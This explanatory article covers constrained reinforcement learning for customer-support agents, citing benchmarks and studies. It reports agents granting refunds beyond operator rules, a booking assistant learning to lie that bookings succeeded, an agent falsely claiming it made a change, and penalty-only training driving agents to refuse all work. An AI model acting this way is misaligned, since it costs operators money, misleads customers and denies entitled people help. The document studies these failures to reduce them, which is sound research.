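# Constrained reinforcement learning for customer-support agents: rewarding satisfaction while keeping to company rules

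## The training problem: a satisfaction score and a set of company rules

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a system to score as high as possible on one measure while it keeps another within bounds. In customer support the system is an agent: a language model that talks with customers, together with the tools it can call to look up orders, cancel bookings or pay refunds. The measure to push up is customer satisfaction. The bounds come from the operator rules, the company's written rules on what the agent may grant, say or do. (The research literature often calls such rules a "policy", a word that in reinforcement learning already means the model's behaviour.)

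Satisfaction and company rules conflict because customers like getting money back whether or not the rules allow it. An unauthorized concession is a refund, voucher, discount or promise that the operator's rules do not permit in the case at hand. An agent that makes such concessions freely will get excellent ratings. Training the agent to refuse whenever it is in doubt would prevent them, but would also make it useless to customers whom the rules entitle to a refund.

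### How an agent learns from a score

Reinforcement learning takes thousands of attempts, so developers let the agent practise on simulated customers. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation built at the Chinese company Meituan around food-delivery complaints about late orders, damaged food and missing items. A second language model plays the customer. Its instructions include a profile, drawn from anonymized service logs, that sets what the customer wants and how talkative, forthcoming, cooperative and excitable the customer is. On each turn, the agent reasons, writes a message and makes a decision, such as issuing a voucher. The conversation ends when the customer is satisfied or refuses outright, or after fifteen rounds. The customer model then returns a satisfaction score, which serves as the reward.

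In other set-ups the agent also calls tools. It writes a request, such as one to cancel a reservation, and a program runs the request on a copy of the company's database. The program then returns the result or an error message as text for the agent's next turn. One complete conversation of this kind, including the tool calls, is called a rollout.

Turning scores into better behaviour is the work of an update rule. Gao and colleagues start from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics problems. The agent handles the same starting situation several times over, which gives a group of rollouts with scores r₁, r₂ and so on. Each rollout then gets an advantage:

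advantage of rollout i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The update makes the words and tool calls in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning it scored above the group's average, and less likely if its advantage is negative. Older methods train an extra model to predict how well a conversation will go and compare the actual score with the prediction. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory, but as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, the advantage then depends entirely on how a rollout compares with the others in its group. If all the rollouts in a group score the same, whether high or low, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that customer. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, while Gao and colleagues used groups of four.

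In its basic form, GRPO also gives every turn in a rollout the same advantage. If a conversation scored well because of a voucher in the sixth turn, the greeting and the apology before it are reinforced equally. Scoring each turn separately can avoid this, but poorly chosen per-turn rewards can make the agent worse. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated airline customers. They first set the per-turn rewards by intuition, with a small bonus for looking things up, and their smaller model's success rate fell from 63.8% to 57.3%. A multi-turn variant of GRPO that rewarded only the final outcome raised the smaller model's rate to 64.6% and a larger model's from 58.0% to 68.0%. The rates rose slightly further, to 66.7% and 69.5%, when the team added per-turn rewards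 based on how well each kind of step predicted success.

GRPO's objective also includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, which measures how far the trained model's word probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the same model before this round of training. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it for each token (a word or piece of a word) as ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the trained one. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Training subtracts it from the objective with a small weight, 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, to keep the model from producing strange text that happens to score well. The KL term can't replace company rules, because it slows any change from the reference model, whether towards unauthorized refunds or away from them.

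### What the rules ask of an agent

Breaches of different operator rules look different, so a training process can detect some more easily than others. The best public examples of such rules are the two rule books in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of support agents. One is for an online shop and the other is for an airline.

Many of the rules determine what a customer may receive. The airline's agent may cancel any booking within 24 hours of purchase, and any flight that the airline itself cancelled. Otherwise, it may cancel business tickets, but it may cancel economy tickets only if the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. A customer who complains about a cancelled flight may receive a certificate worth 100 dollars per passenger, but only if they have silver or gold membership, travel insurance or a business ticket. Software enforces some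 of the rules, for example by returning an error if a payment method is not in the customer's profile. But the cancellation tool does not check whether the rules allow a cancellation, and the rule book states that the agent must check this itself. During training, an agent can discover unauthorized concessions through tools that lack such checks.

Other rules are procedures, which govern the order of steps. The shop's agent must first identify the customer by email, or by name and postcode, even if the customer gives an account number. Before making any change, it must list the details and wait for an explicit yes. It must pass the conversation to a human employee (a handover) if and only if the request is outside its powers.

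Budgets work differently again, since no single conversation can break one. Gao and colleagues wanted their agent to issue vouchers in fewer than 30% of conversations. Each voucher may be reasonable on its own, but when they trained the agent without a penalty for vouchers, it issued them in 38.8% of conversations. They treat the task as a constrained Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for maximizing a reward while keeping an average, here the voucher rate, under a limit.

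Finally, both rule books limit what the agent may say. They forbid it to invent information or procedures, and the airline's agent may not bring up compensation unless the customer complains and explicitly asks for it. Breaking such rules can cost the company money. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, because its website chatbot had wrongly stated that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. A promise can therefore be an unauthorized concession, and a training process that checks only refunds will miss it.

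### What a benchmark score leaves out

The shop and the airline belong to τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues built at the company Sierra and which remains, with its successor, a common yardstick for support agents. Each of its 165 tasks gives a simulated customer a secret brief. In one, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair; if only one of the two is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money. The designers wrote and rewrote each brief until the rules and the customer's wishes together left just one correct outcome. Scoring is then mechanical:

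reward = (final database matches the correct one) × (messages contain the required information)

Each factor is either 0 or 1. In the water-bottle task, the agent must enter the return in the database and change nothing else there, and its messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

Checking the final database against the correct one gives a very different training reward from a customer's rating. The correct database already takes the rules into account, so a forbidden refund fails the task however pleased the customer is. Modecrua and colleagues trained on this kind of signal and report that their agent learned to resist manipulation. Their example is a customer who flatters the agent heavily while asking for cancellations. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the untrained model had failed by entering the wrong reservation number and the wrong airports, not by giving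 in. The larger difficulty is that someone must work out the correct outcome for every task in advance. A live support desk doesn't have these outcomes, so satisfaction ratings are attractive there, but the rules then need a separate signal.

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telecom domain in which the customer has tools too. For example, the agent may ask the customer to switch off airplane mode, which changes the settings on a simulated phone. A task can now use five kinds of check: the final database, conditions on the final state (is the phone connected?), statements about the conversation that a reader could judge true or false, required information, and required actions. Each task uses only some of them, and telecom tasks use only the conditions on the final state. The team also checked the simulated customers by hand and found mistakes in 47% of airline conversations,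 40% of retail ones and 16% of telecom ones. Most were harmless, but in 13% of the airline conversations the mistake made the task impossible. Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, also found that simulated customers strayed from their briefs, typically late in a conversation, which is when a simulated customer would give a satisfaction score.

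A good score on these tests is weaker evidence that an agent obeys the rules than one might hope, at least in retail, where common sense is enough to follow most of them. When Yao and colleagues removed the rules from the instructions of GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, its success rate on retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. On airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

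A check of the final database catches the most obvious violations. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an airline agent that cancels a booking it should have refused to cancel. The conversation ends politely, but the episode fails because the database differs from the correct one. The check misses any violation that leaves the final database correct. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this at the outset, giving the example of an agent that processes the right return without waiting for the customer to confirm.

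Later audits measured this gap. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, had language models extract the rules from the agent's instructions and compare them with its conversations. In 48 of the 58 conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect score, it broke at least one procedural rule. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because by far the most frequent breach was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which no customer would notice. But the same audit found seven instances in which another model, o4-mini, changed accounts without verifying who was asking. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a narrower count over 1,368 retail conversations. In 17 of them the agent looked up products before authenticating the customer, and 13 of those received full marks. None of the retail checks tests the order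 of authentication. For the airline, Im cites Rabinovich and colleagues, who found that 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data broke a rule even though the final database was correct.

The τ-bench reward misses improper promises more completely. Its second factor checks the agent's messages for required information, but nothing in the formula checks for forbidden statements. An agent could process a return correctly, mention both required figures, offer a discount that does not exist, and still score 1. The reward also misses budget violations, because the benchmark scores each conversation separately.

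### The refund desk

A small invented example makes the methods easier to compare. A refund desk serves 100 customers, and the agent either grants or refuses each one a refund. Company rules entitle 60 of them to a refund. Another 30 have no claim but will accept a refusal if the agent gives reasons. The last 10 have no claim but insist on a refund anyway. Every customer who gets a refund gives a satisfaction score of 0.9, while the score for a refusal depends on the customer.

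| Customers | Number | Do the rules allow a refund? | Score if granted | Score if refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entitled | 60 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Not entitled, accept a reasoned refusal | 30 | No | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Not entitled, insist | 10 | No | 0.9 | 0.1 |

An agent that grants everything has an average satisfaction score of 0.90 and makes 40 unauthorized refunds. An agent that follows the rules exactly makes none, and averages (60 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.70. An agent that refuses everyone also makes no unauthorized refunds, but its average is 0.28. The last two agents are equal if only violations are counted.

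Every training method has to manage the gap of 0.20 between granting everything and full compliance. An unauthorized refund raises the score by 0.4 with a customer who would have accepted a refusal and by 0.8 with one who insists, so the 10 insistent customers account for two fifths of the gap.

When satisfaction is the only reward, GRPO trains the agent to give refunds that break the rules. Suppose the agent meets an insistent customer four times, refuses a refund three times and gives in once. The scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.35. The refund gets an advantage of +1.73 and each refusal gets −0.58, so the update favours giving in. With a customer who would have accepted a refusal, the scores are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, but the advantages are the same because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gain. The update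 therefore favours the refund just as strongly for both customers. It also favours refunding a customer who is entitled to the money, which is correct. The satisfaction reward doesn't distinguish the 60 customers from the other 40. That information has to enter training through a violation signal, a number, usually 0 or 1, that marks whether the agent broke a rule.

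## Why a satisfaction reward leads to unauthorized concessions

The customer who rates a conversation also receives any refund granted in it. The company pays for the refund, and its other customers may eventually pay too through higher prices, but none of them rates the conversation. The rating arrives as soon as the conversation ends, while the cost appears later, in accounts that aren't used in training. Gao and colleagues call complaints "false successes" when an agent resolves them by spending too much, for instance on unnecessary compensation.

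Giving customers money is also an easy way for an agent to score well. Explaining a refusal takes some understanding of the case and the customer, while a refund pleases customers who want one, whatever their complaint. An agent that has learned only to offer money therefore scores higher than one that has learned all the rules.

### The formal argument

The mathematics comes from work on a related problem, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, asked when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes this tendency worse. They start from the usual objective, which is to maximize the reward minus a weighted KL term. The ideal solution has a simple form:

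new probability of a response = original probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here β is 1 divided by the weight of the KL term, so a larger β means stronger optimization. Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the original model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Now take any behaviour that a response either shows or does not show, and let p be the original model's rate of showing it. Training changes that rate by

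p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over responses with the behaviour, and m₀ is the same average over the rest. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Under weak optimization, this just means that responses with the behaviour have the higher average reward. Under strong optimization, a few responses with extremely high rewards can tip the result even if the ordinary averages point the other way.

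The same derivation applies to unauthorized refunds, because nothing in it is specific to agreement. Suppose the agent at the refund desk initially gives in to 10% of the customers who have no claim, and the KL weight is 0.2, so β = 5. The formula raises that rate to 86% with insistent customers and to 45% with customers who would accept a refusal. The expected number of unauthorized refunds among the 40 customers rises from 4 to 22, and a smaller KL weight would raise it further. The rate rises more with insistent customers because the formula uses raw scores. GRPO removes that difference by dividing by the standard deviation. If the agent never gave in at the start, p would be zero and training would have nothing to reinforce.

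Shapira and colleagues also trace where a reward for agreement comes from. In RLHF, people choose between pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. A reward model that reproduces their preferences exactly gives agreement the higher average reward whenever the log-odds that people prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one are positive on average. To find out how often existing reward models favor agreement, the team generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the team sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and rarer on the others, as the theory predicts.

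The 30 to 40% figure doesn't carry over to refunds, because the customer who rates the decision also gets the money. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, since that person may share the mistake in the prompt. Wanting a refund is a more direct reason to rate a concession highly, and it requires no subtle bias among raters.

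### Concessions without a satisfaction reward

The harm a satisfaction reward can do depends partly on how readily models make concessions before they are trained on it. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ServiceBench, a benchmark built from real complaints that customers posted on X. It has 2,500 scenarios about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery services. A simulated customer reveals the details gradually, and the agent may offer up to 200 US dollars in goodwill (a voucher or credit meant as an apology). The agent is instructed to offer goodwill only when the company is at fault or the customer has suffered significantly, and to offer no more than necessary. GPT-5 then rates the agent's manner, the process and the outcome from 1 to 5, and the average is the quality score.

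Agents that offered more goodwill did not serve customers better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro offered 15.2% less goodwill than GPT-5 but scored slightly higher across the five industries, at about 3.65 against 3.58. This ranking is uncertain, because GPT-5 came out slightly ahead when the team rescored conversations with four different judges. Qwen3-32B offered 40.2% more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro and scored only about 3.10. Offering very little didn't help either, since Llama 3.3 70B offered by far the least and scored about 2.54.

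Customer acceptance doesn't always reflect such differences. Customers accepted Qwen3-32B's handling in about 89% of conversations, nearly the same share as for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A reward based on acceptance would have scored the two agents about equally, although one spent far more and did worse by the judge's standards.

The agents also offered money before they knew much about the complaint. In 92% of conversations, Qwen3-32B made a goodwill offer in its first reply, when the customer had revealed less than a fifth of the relevant information. GPT-4o mini did so in 62.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro waited longer, but had made an offer by the second turn in 79%. Most of the models offered more for more serious failures, so they could tell a serious complaint from a trivial one. Ng and colleagues conclude that agents use goodwill as a shortcut to closing the complaint. When the researchers gave agents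 the full story at the start, quality improved but spending also rose moderately, so early offers do not explain all of the generosity.

ServiceBench mostly measures how agents use money they have authority to spend, so its evidence about rule-breaking is indirect. In one published conversation, however, an agent exceeded its spending limit. A customer could not use a 399-dollar airline lounge membership on the trip they had bought it for. Qwen3-32B offered 50 dollars, then 200, and after further objections 300, which was 100 over its limit. It then went back to 200, and the customer left to dispute the charge with the bank.

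Ng and colleagues also showed that training can reduce this generosity. They first trained the small model Qwen3-8B to imitate 5,125 good replies selected from the tested models' conversations (supervised fine-tuning). They then used 1,018 pairs of replies to train it to make the better one in each pair more likely (direct preference optimization).

| Agent | Quality score | Customers who accepted | Average goodwill (US dollars) |
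|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 2.95 | 78.6% | 86.25 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.47 | 90.7% | 51.05 |
| After preference training as well | 3.58 | 95.8% | 44.59 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 3.44 | 94.7% | 57.95 |

Spending almost halved while more customers accepted the outcome, so less generosity need not mean less satisfaction. But the team selected the training examples with the judge's scores and by hand, looking for the behaviour they wanted, and customers had no part in the choice. The result therefore does not show what the same model would have learned from customers' ratings.

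Anthropic saw similar behavior in a real shop. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. They talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and it let many people use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The model announced a plan to eliminate discount codes but was offering them again within days.

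Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company switched to newer Claude models and gave the shopkeeper better tools and a second AI agent as its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, the chief executive tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. A violation signal that checked only discounts would have shown a great improvement.

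Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems stemmed from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. This is plausible and fits the argument about RLHF, but nobody ran the shop with a differently trained model to check. The customers were also unusual, since many were trying to trick the shopkeeper. Because the shopkeeper was allowed to set prices, most of its concessions were bad business decisions rather than unauthorized ones.

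Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested unauthorized concessions more directly. The benchmark has 100 scripted messages in which customers try to manipulate an agent into giving them something they shouldn't get, across ten kinds of service. Zhang sent them to five models and had two judge models score each first reply from 0 to 5 for how far the agent went along. Counting a 4 or 5 as a success for the customer, and adjusting for the kind of service and the judge, the success rates were:

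| Model | Adjusted success rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% |

The kind of service mattered even more. About 56% of attempts succeeded against airline support, 28% against a hotel front desk and about 2% against a second-hand marketplace, although these estimates are rough because each service received an average of ten messages. The agents had no tools and could not move money, so a success means only that the agent agreed to something. An agreement alone can still cost a company money, as the Air Canada case shows.

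### Yielding to the right customers

Some customers who push back are right, and an agent that never gives in would fail them. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, therefore measured two things separately: how well a model distinguishes justified from unjustified pressure, and how reluctant it is to yield at all. Seven models answered test questions, and a simulated user then argued for a different answer. If the model's answer was correct, the user argued for a wrong one, and if it was wrong, the user argued for the correct one. Let H be the share of conversations in which the model yields to a user who is right, and F the share in which it yields to a user who is wrong. Then

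discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F)

reluctance c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

At the refund desk, H is the share of the 60 entitled customers who get a refund, and F is the share of the other 40 who get one. An agent with H = 84% and F = 16% makes about 6 unauthorized refunds and wrongly refuses about 10 customers. Its d′ is 2 and its c is 0. Suppose training makes it stricter with everyone, so that H falls to 50% and F to 2.3%. Unauthorized refunds drop to about 1, but wrongful refusals rise to 30. The agent's c has risen to 1 because it is stricter, but its d′ is still 2 because it is no better at telling who is entitled to a refund.

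OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro yielded to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations, with d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. Three small Ministral models and DeepSeek-V3.2 yielded to wrong users in 53 to 97% of conversations, depending on the model and the type of pressure, and their d′ stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B yielded in 96 to 100% of conversations whether the user was right or wrong. Five of the seven models yielded more readily when the user cited a textbook that the model couldn't check, while stronger wording had little effect.

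Basta and colleagues also instructed models to change an answer only if re-examining the question supported the change. When users claimed authority, this instruction cut Llama's rate of yielding to users who were wrong from 97% to 11%. It also cut the rate of yielding to users who were right from 99% to 38%.

In a second study, the same models worked as support agents that were allowed to change a customer's email address only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Five of them, including Llama, never made the change in any of their 960 conversations without valid verification, and they acted on at least 98% of verified requests. So a model's readiness to abandon a correct answer did not predict whether it would break the rule. Two of the small models did worse. Ministral 3B broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, mostly after the customer claimed authority. Ministral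 8B rarely broke it, but it refused half of the verified requests, and in another 20% it falsely told the customer that it had made the change.

These agents did much better than Zhang's, probably in large part because the rule was clear. The system message stated whether the customer was verified, so the agent had nothing to judge. A refund for damaged food may depend on the customer's account of the damage, which makes it easier for pressure to sway the agent. The second study also covers only one kind of request, which doesn't involve a refund.

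### What a satisfaction reward adds

These experiments show how readily models concede after general assistant training, which is the baseline from which satisfaction training would start. None of them trained an agent on customers' ratings. To measure how much satisfaction training adds to this tendency, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same simulated customers, rewarding one for satisfaction and the other for correct outcomes, and count each copy's unauthorized concessions. None of the studies discussed here made that comparison, and the rest of the evidence is indirect.

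Training on user feedback can also produce other behaviours that please users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes reinforcement learning on simulated users' feedback, in which a booking assistant had a tool that returned errors. The assistant learned to lie that the booking had succeeded, which is close to an improper promise, because the lie could earn good feedback in the short term. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a harmless effect that grew with the weight placed on users' "love" reactions in training. The share of replies containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with a moderate weight and to 2.8% with a high one, because messages such as "bye, sending love!" had earned such reactions before.

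*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined agents that learn from a memory of earlier cases. The team wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose the kind of action that had earned good feedback even though it harmed the user or the business. A service agent, for example, offered refunds that nobody had asked for. This links feedback directly to over-refunding, but the agent learned this from text in its instructions, with no change to the model itself. The 60% figure covers all four fields, and the team wrote the histories to contain a misleading pattern.

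The closest case involving training is Gao and colleagues' food-delivery agent, which exceeded its voucher budget when trained without a penalty for issuing vouchers. But the budget counts every voucher, whether or not the customer had a good claim to it.

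## Fixed penalties for breaking a rule

The simplest way to use a violation signal in training is to subtract a fixed amount from the score each time the agent breaks a rule, as Gao and colleagues did with vouchers in one of their food-delivery runs:

reward = satisfaction − penalty weight × number of violations

The developer chooses the penalty weight before training and keeps it fixed. Breaking a rule increases the agent's reward only if it raises satisfaction by more than this weight.

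Suppose that the violation signal at the refund desk catches every unauthorized refund and never raises a false alarm. The best behaviour then changes at weights of 0.4 and 0.8, the gains from refunding a customer who would accept a refusal and one who insists:

| Penalty weight | Who gets an unauthorized refund | Unauthorized refunds per 100 customers | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Everyone without a claim | 40 | 0.90 |
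| Between 0.4 and 0.8 | Only customers who insist | 10 | 0.78 |
| Above 0.8 | Nobody | 0 | 0.70 |

A weight of 0.6 is two thirds of the highest score a customer can give, yet it leaves 10 unauthorized refunds in 100. The 60 entitled customers get refunds at every weight because those refunds never trigger the penalty. Violations fall in steps as the weight rises, and no weight makes the agent settle at 5 unauthorized refunds, because at exactly 0.8 it earns the same reward whether it refuses the insistent customers or gives in to them.

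GRPO makes the steps sharper because the size of a gain doesn't affect the advantage. In the earlier group of three refusals and one refund to an insistent customer, a penalty weight of 0.6 lowers the refund's score to 0.3. That is still higher than the 0.1 for a refusal, so the refund's advantage stays at +1.73. A weight of 0.9 lowers the refund's score to 0, below that of a refusal, and its advantage becomes −1.73.

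A strong KL term smooths out the steps. In the earlier calculation, where the untrained agent gave in 10% of the time and the KL weight was 0.2, a penalty weight of 0.9 lowers the rate of giving in to insistent customers to only about 6%. Getting it below 1% takes a penalty weight of about 1.3.

If satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, any penalty weight above 1 outweighs whatever the agent could gain from a single violation. No weight can guarantee this when the reward has no upper bound, as it might if the company added sales revenue to it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) advises against penalties for this reason. Large weights also magnify errors in the violation signal. With a weight of 10, false alarms on just over 7% of permitted refunds would be enough to make refusing entitled customers the better choice for the agent.

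### Scaling the reward down instead

A developer can also multiply the reward by a factor below 1 when the agent breaks a rule. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes two problems with multiplying by zero. Breaking a rule would raise a negative reward to zero, and after one violation, a second would not reduce the reward any further.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) uses a gentler version for an agent that answers questions about a referral program at the company T-Tech. The reward is multiplied by 0.4 + 0.6g, where g is a judge model's score for how well the answer follows the rules, so even an answer with the worst breach keeps 40% of its reward. At the refund desk, this factor would behave much like a penalty weight of 0.6. An unauthorized refund would score 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, less than the 0.5 for refusing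 a customer who accepts the refusal but more than the 0.1 for refusing one who insists.

T-Tech's reward measured factual accuracy and completeness but not customer ratings, so the agent probably had less incentive to break rules. One rule forbids the agent from telling an invited customer the bonus that the person who invited them will get, even if the agent has looked up the correct figure. Adding the factor lowered the share of text answers that a second judge flagged for unsupported claims or broken rules from 26.7% to 17.2%. The agent also answered more requests in text (79.8%, up from 70.0%), so the improvement didn't come from answering less often. The share of responses that addressed the customer's need hardly changed (60.2% before, 59.1% after).

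Stoianov and colleagues later replaced the single compliance score with ten yes-or-no checks, each with a weight between 0.1 and 0.5. They derived the checks from 674 answers that professional assessors had reviewed. They kept only those that flagged the agent in more than 5% of dialogues and significantly more often than they flagged human staff, which helps avoid penalizing normal service. Flagged answers fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, text answers rose from 78.2% to 89.3%, and responses that addressed the customer's need rose from 60.5% to 70.5%. The team added a penalty for missing the customer's need at the same time, so the separate weights may not account for all of the improvement.

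The finished agent then handled live traffic for eight days. It closed 80.8% of conversations without a human, compared with 63.3% for the older scripted bot, and experts found critical errors in 0.7% of the segments they reviewed. This is the best evidence that a support agent trained with penalties can still be useful. But the agent can only look things up and hands off any request that requires action, so customers could not have talked it into paying a refund.

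### Where the penalty lands

A penalty can lower the score of a whole conversation, a single turn, or only the words in the forbidden tool call. In principle, the best behaviour may be the same in all three cases, but the agent learns it differently in each.

Suppose the refund desk also requires the agent to verify a customer's identity before paying, and skipping this step reduces the reward by 0.3. In four rollouts with a customer who is entitled to a refund, the agent refuses twice (0.2 each), pays correctly once (0.9), and pays once without verifying (0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6). The mean reward is 0.475, so the rollout that broke the rule has a normalized advantage of +0.42. If the penalty applies to the conversation as a whole, GRPO makes everything in that rollout more likely, including the unverified payment. The advantage turns negative only once the agent has stopped refusing such customers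 and mostly pays them correctly.

In *RL-ADA*, Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji (2026) trained a small banking agent against a second model that played misleading customers. They split each conversation into samples that end at one of the agent's decisions. The reward falls by 1.2 if the agent misses identity verification and by 1.8 if it never uses the tool that the request calls for. These deductions are large enough to keep the signal from the simulated conversation negative, however well the rest goes. After training, the agent looked up the account first in 83% of test runs, up from 58%. The test had only 12 scenarios, and the team did not vary the penalties, so the improvement may have come more from the rest of the training. The overall failure rate stayed at 33%. The trained agent always chose the right tool, and its failures were in procedure and conversation quality.

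The narrowest option is to penalize only the offending action, as Li and Shi (2026) do in *RLVP*. Their rules are meant for an assistant that makes phone calls and deals with customer service on people's behalf, like the one from Pine AI, where Li works. For example, the assistant must not call outside business hours or keep calling someone who doesn't answer, and it must complete the bank's authentication. Breaking these rules often makes the task look more successful, so rewarding only the outcome will not teach the assistant to follow them.

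### Penalizing the path and rewarding the outcome

In Li and Shi's method, an executable checker examines each action together with the state just before it. The checker penalizes the tokens of any action that breaks a rule and credits the tokens of any action that fulfils an obligation, such as completing a required check. The whole conversation still receives its outcome reward.

The method normalizes the outcome and rule signals separately before adding them. Otherwise, a large spread in outcomes would outweigh the rule signal, as in the identity example, where the 0.7 gap between paying and refusing exceeds the 0.3 penalty. Separate normalization lets training discourage the premature payment while reinforcing the rest of a successful conversation. In a related experiment on multi-step file tasks, combining the rule signals into one total score doubled the number of episodes the agent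 needed.

Separate rule signals also help when all the outcomes in a group are the same and GRPO would otherwise learn nothing from it. Li and Shi express this with the variance of a combined reward, in which b is the weight on the rule score:

variance of total = variance of outcome + b² × variance of rule score + 2b × covariance of the two

If the outcomes are identical, the first and last terms are zero, and the agent learns only from the middle one. Early in training some rollouts usually break a given rule while others keep it, so the middle term is rarely zero. On the file tasks, 65% of updates carried no signal when the agent trained on outcomes alone, compared with 8% when penalties and credits were added.

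The main experiments used synthetic system-administration and customer-service tasks with three kinds of rule: check a precondition before acting, don't repeat a request that has just been refused, and read a record before changing it. Agents trained only on outcomes solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. With the full method, almost all episodes were free of violations and task success stayed high, for models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The agents took about as many actions as before. The researchers could control the customer-service tasks closely, but none included a customer pressing for an undeserved refund.

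Li and Shi then moved to TerminalBench, a benchmark in which the agent types commands into a real computer system and the checker penalizes destructive ones, such as deleting a database:

| | With penalties | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Task success | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

Averaged over five training runs, violations fell to less than a fifth of their previous level, and the agent did more useful work than before. This evidence is limited because the 4-billion-parameter model hardly ever solved a task, so it seldom had to choose between finishing the job and keeping the rules. An agent handling refunds faces that choice with every insistent customer. Li and Shi expect the benefit to persist at higher success rates but acknowledge that they haven't yet tested this on a capable model.

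### The inaction trap

An agent trained only on penalties can most easily get a perfect score by doing nothing, because doing nothing breaks no prohibition. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. They demonstrated it on theorem proving, where the agent writes a proof step by step and software checks each step. With a penalty for faulty steps and no reward for finished proofs, task success fell to essentially zero in all three training runs. When they added a credit for progress to the penalty, one run recovered completely and the other two stayed at zero. Runs with rewards and no penalty never collapsed. Similarly, for an agent handling refunds, only the satisfaction score makes helping customers within the rules better than refusing everyone.

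Li and Shi draw four design rules from their experiments:

- Penalize specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress, since an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
- Keep the outcome reward as the main driver of the task.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that complies.
- Make sure that the agent can discover the compliant behaviour early in training, and that it cannot fake it.

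The credit gives the agent a behavior to aim for, and learning was slower and less stable without it. But an agent may pursue the credit for its own sake. On the file tasks, agents that kept receiving rule signals after they had learned the rules drifted towards long, over-compliant episodes, and the remedy was to phase the signals out. For a ban on unauthorized refunds, the natural choice would be to credit a well-explained refusal. The checker would then have to confirm that the customer was not entitled to a refund, or the agent could earn credit by refusing customers who were.

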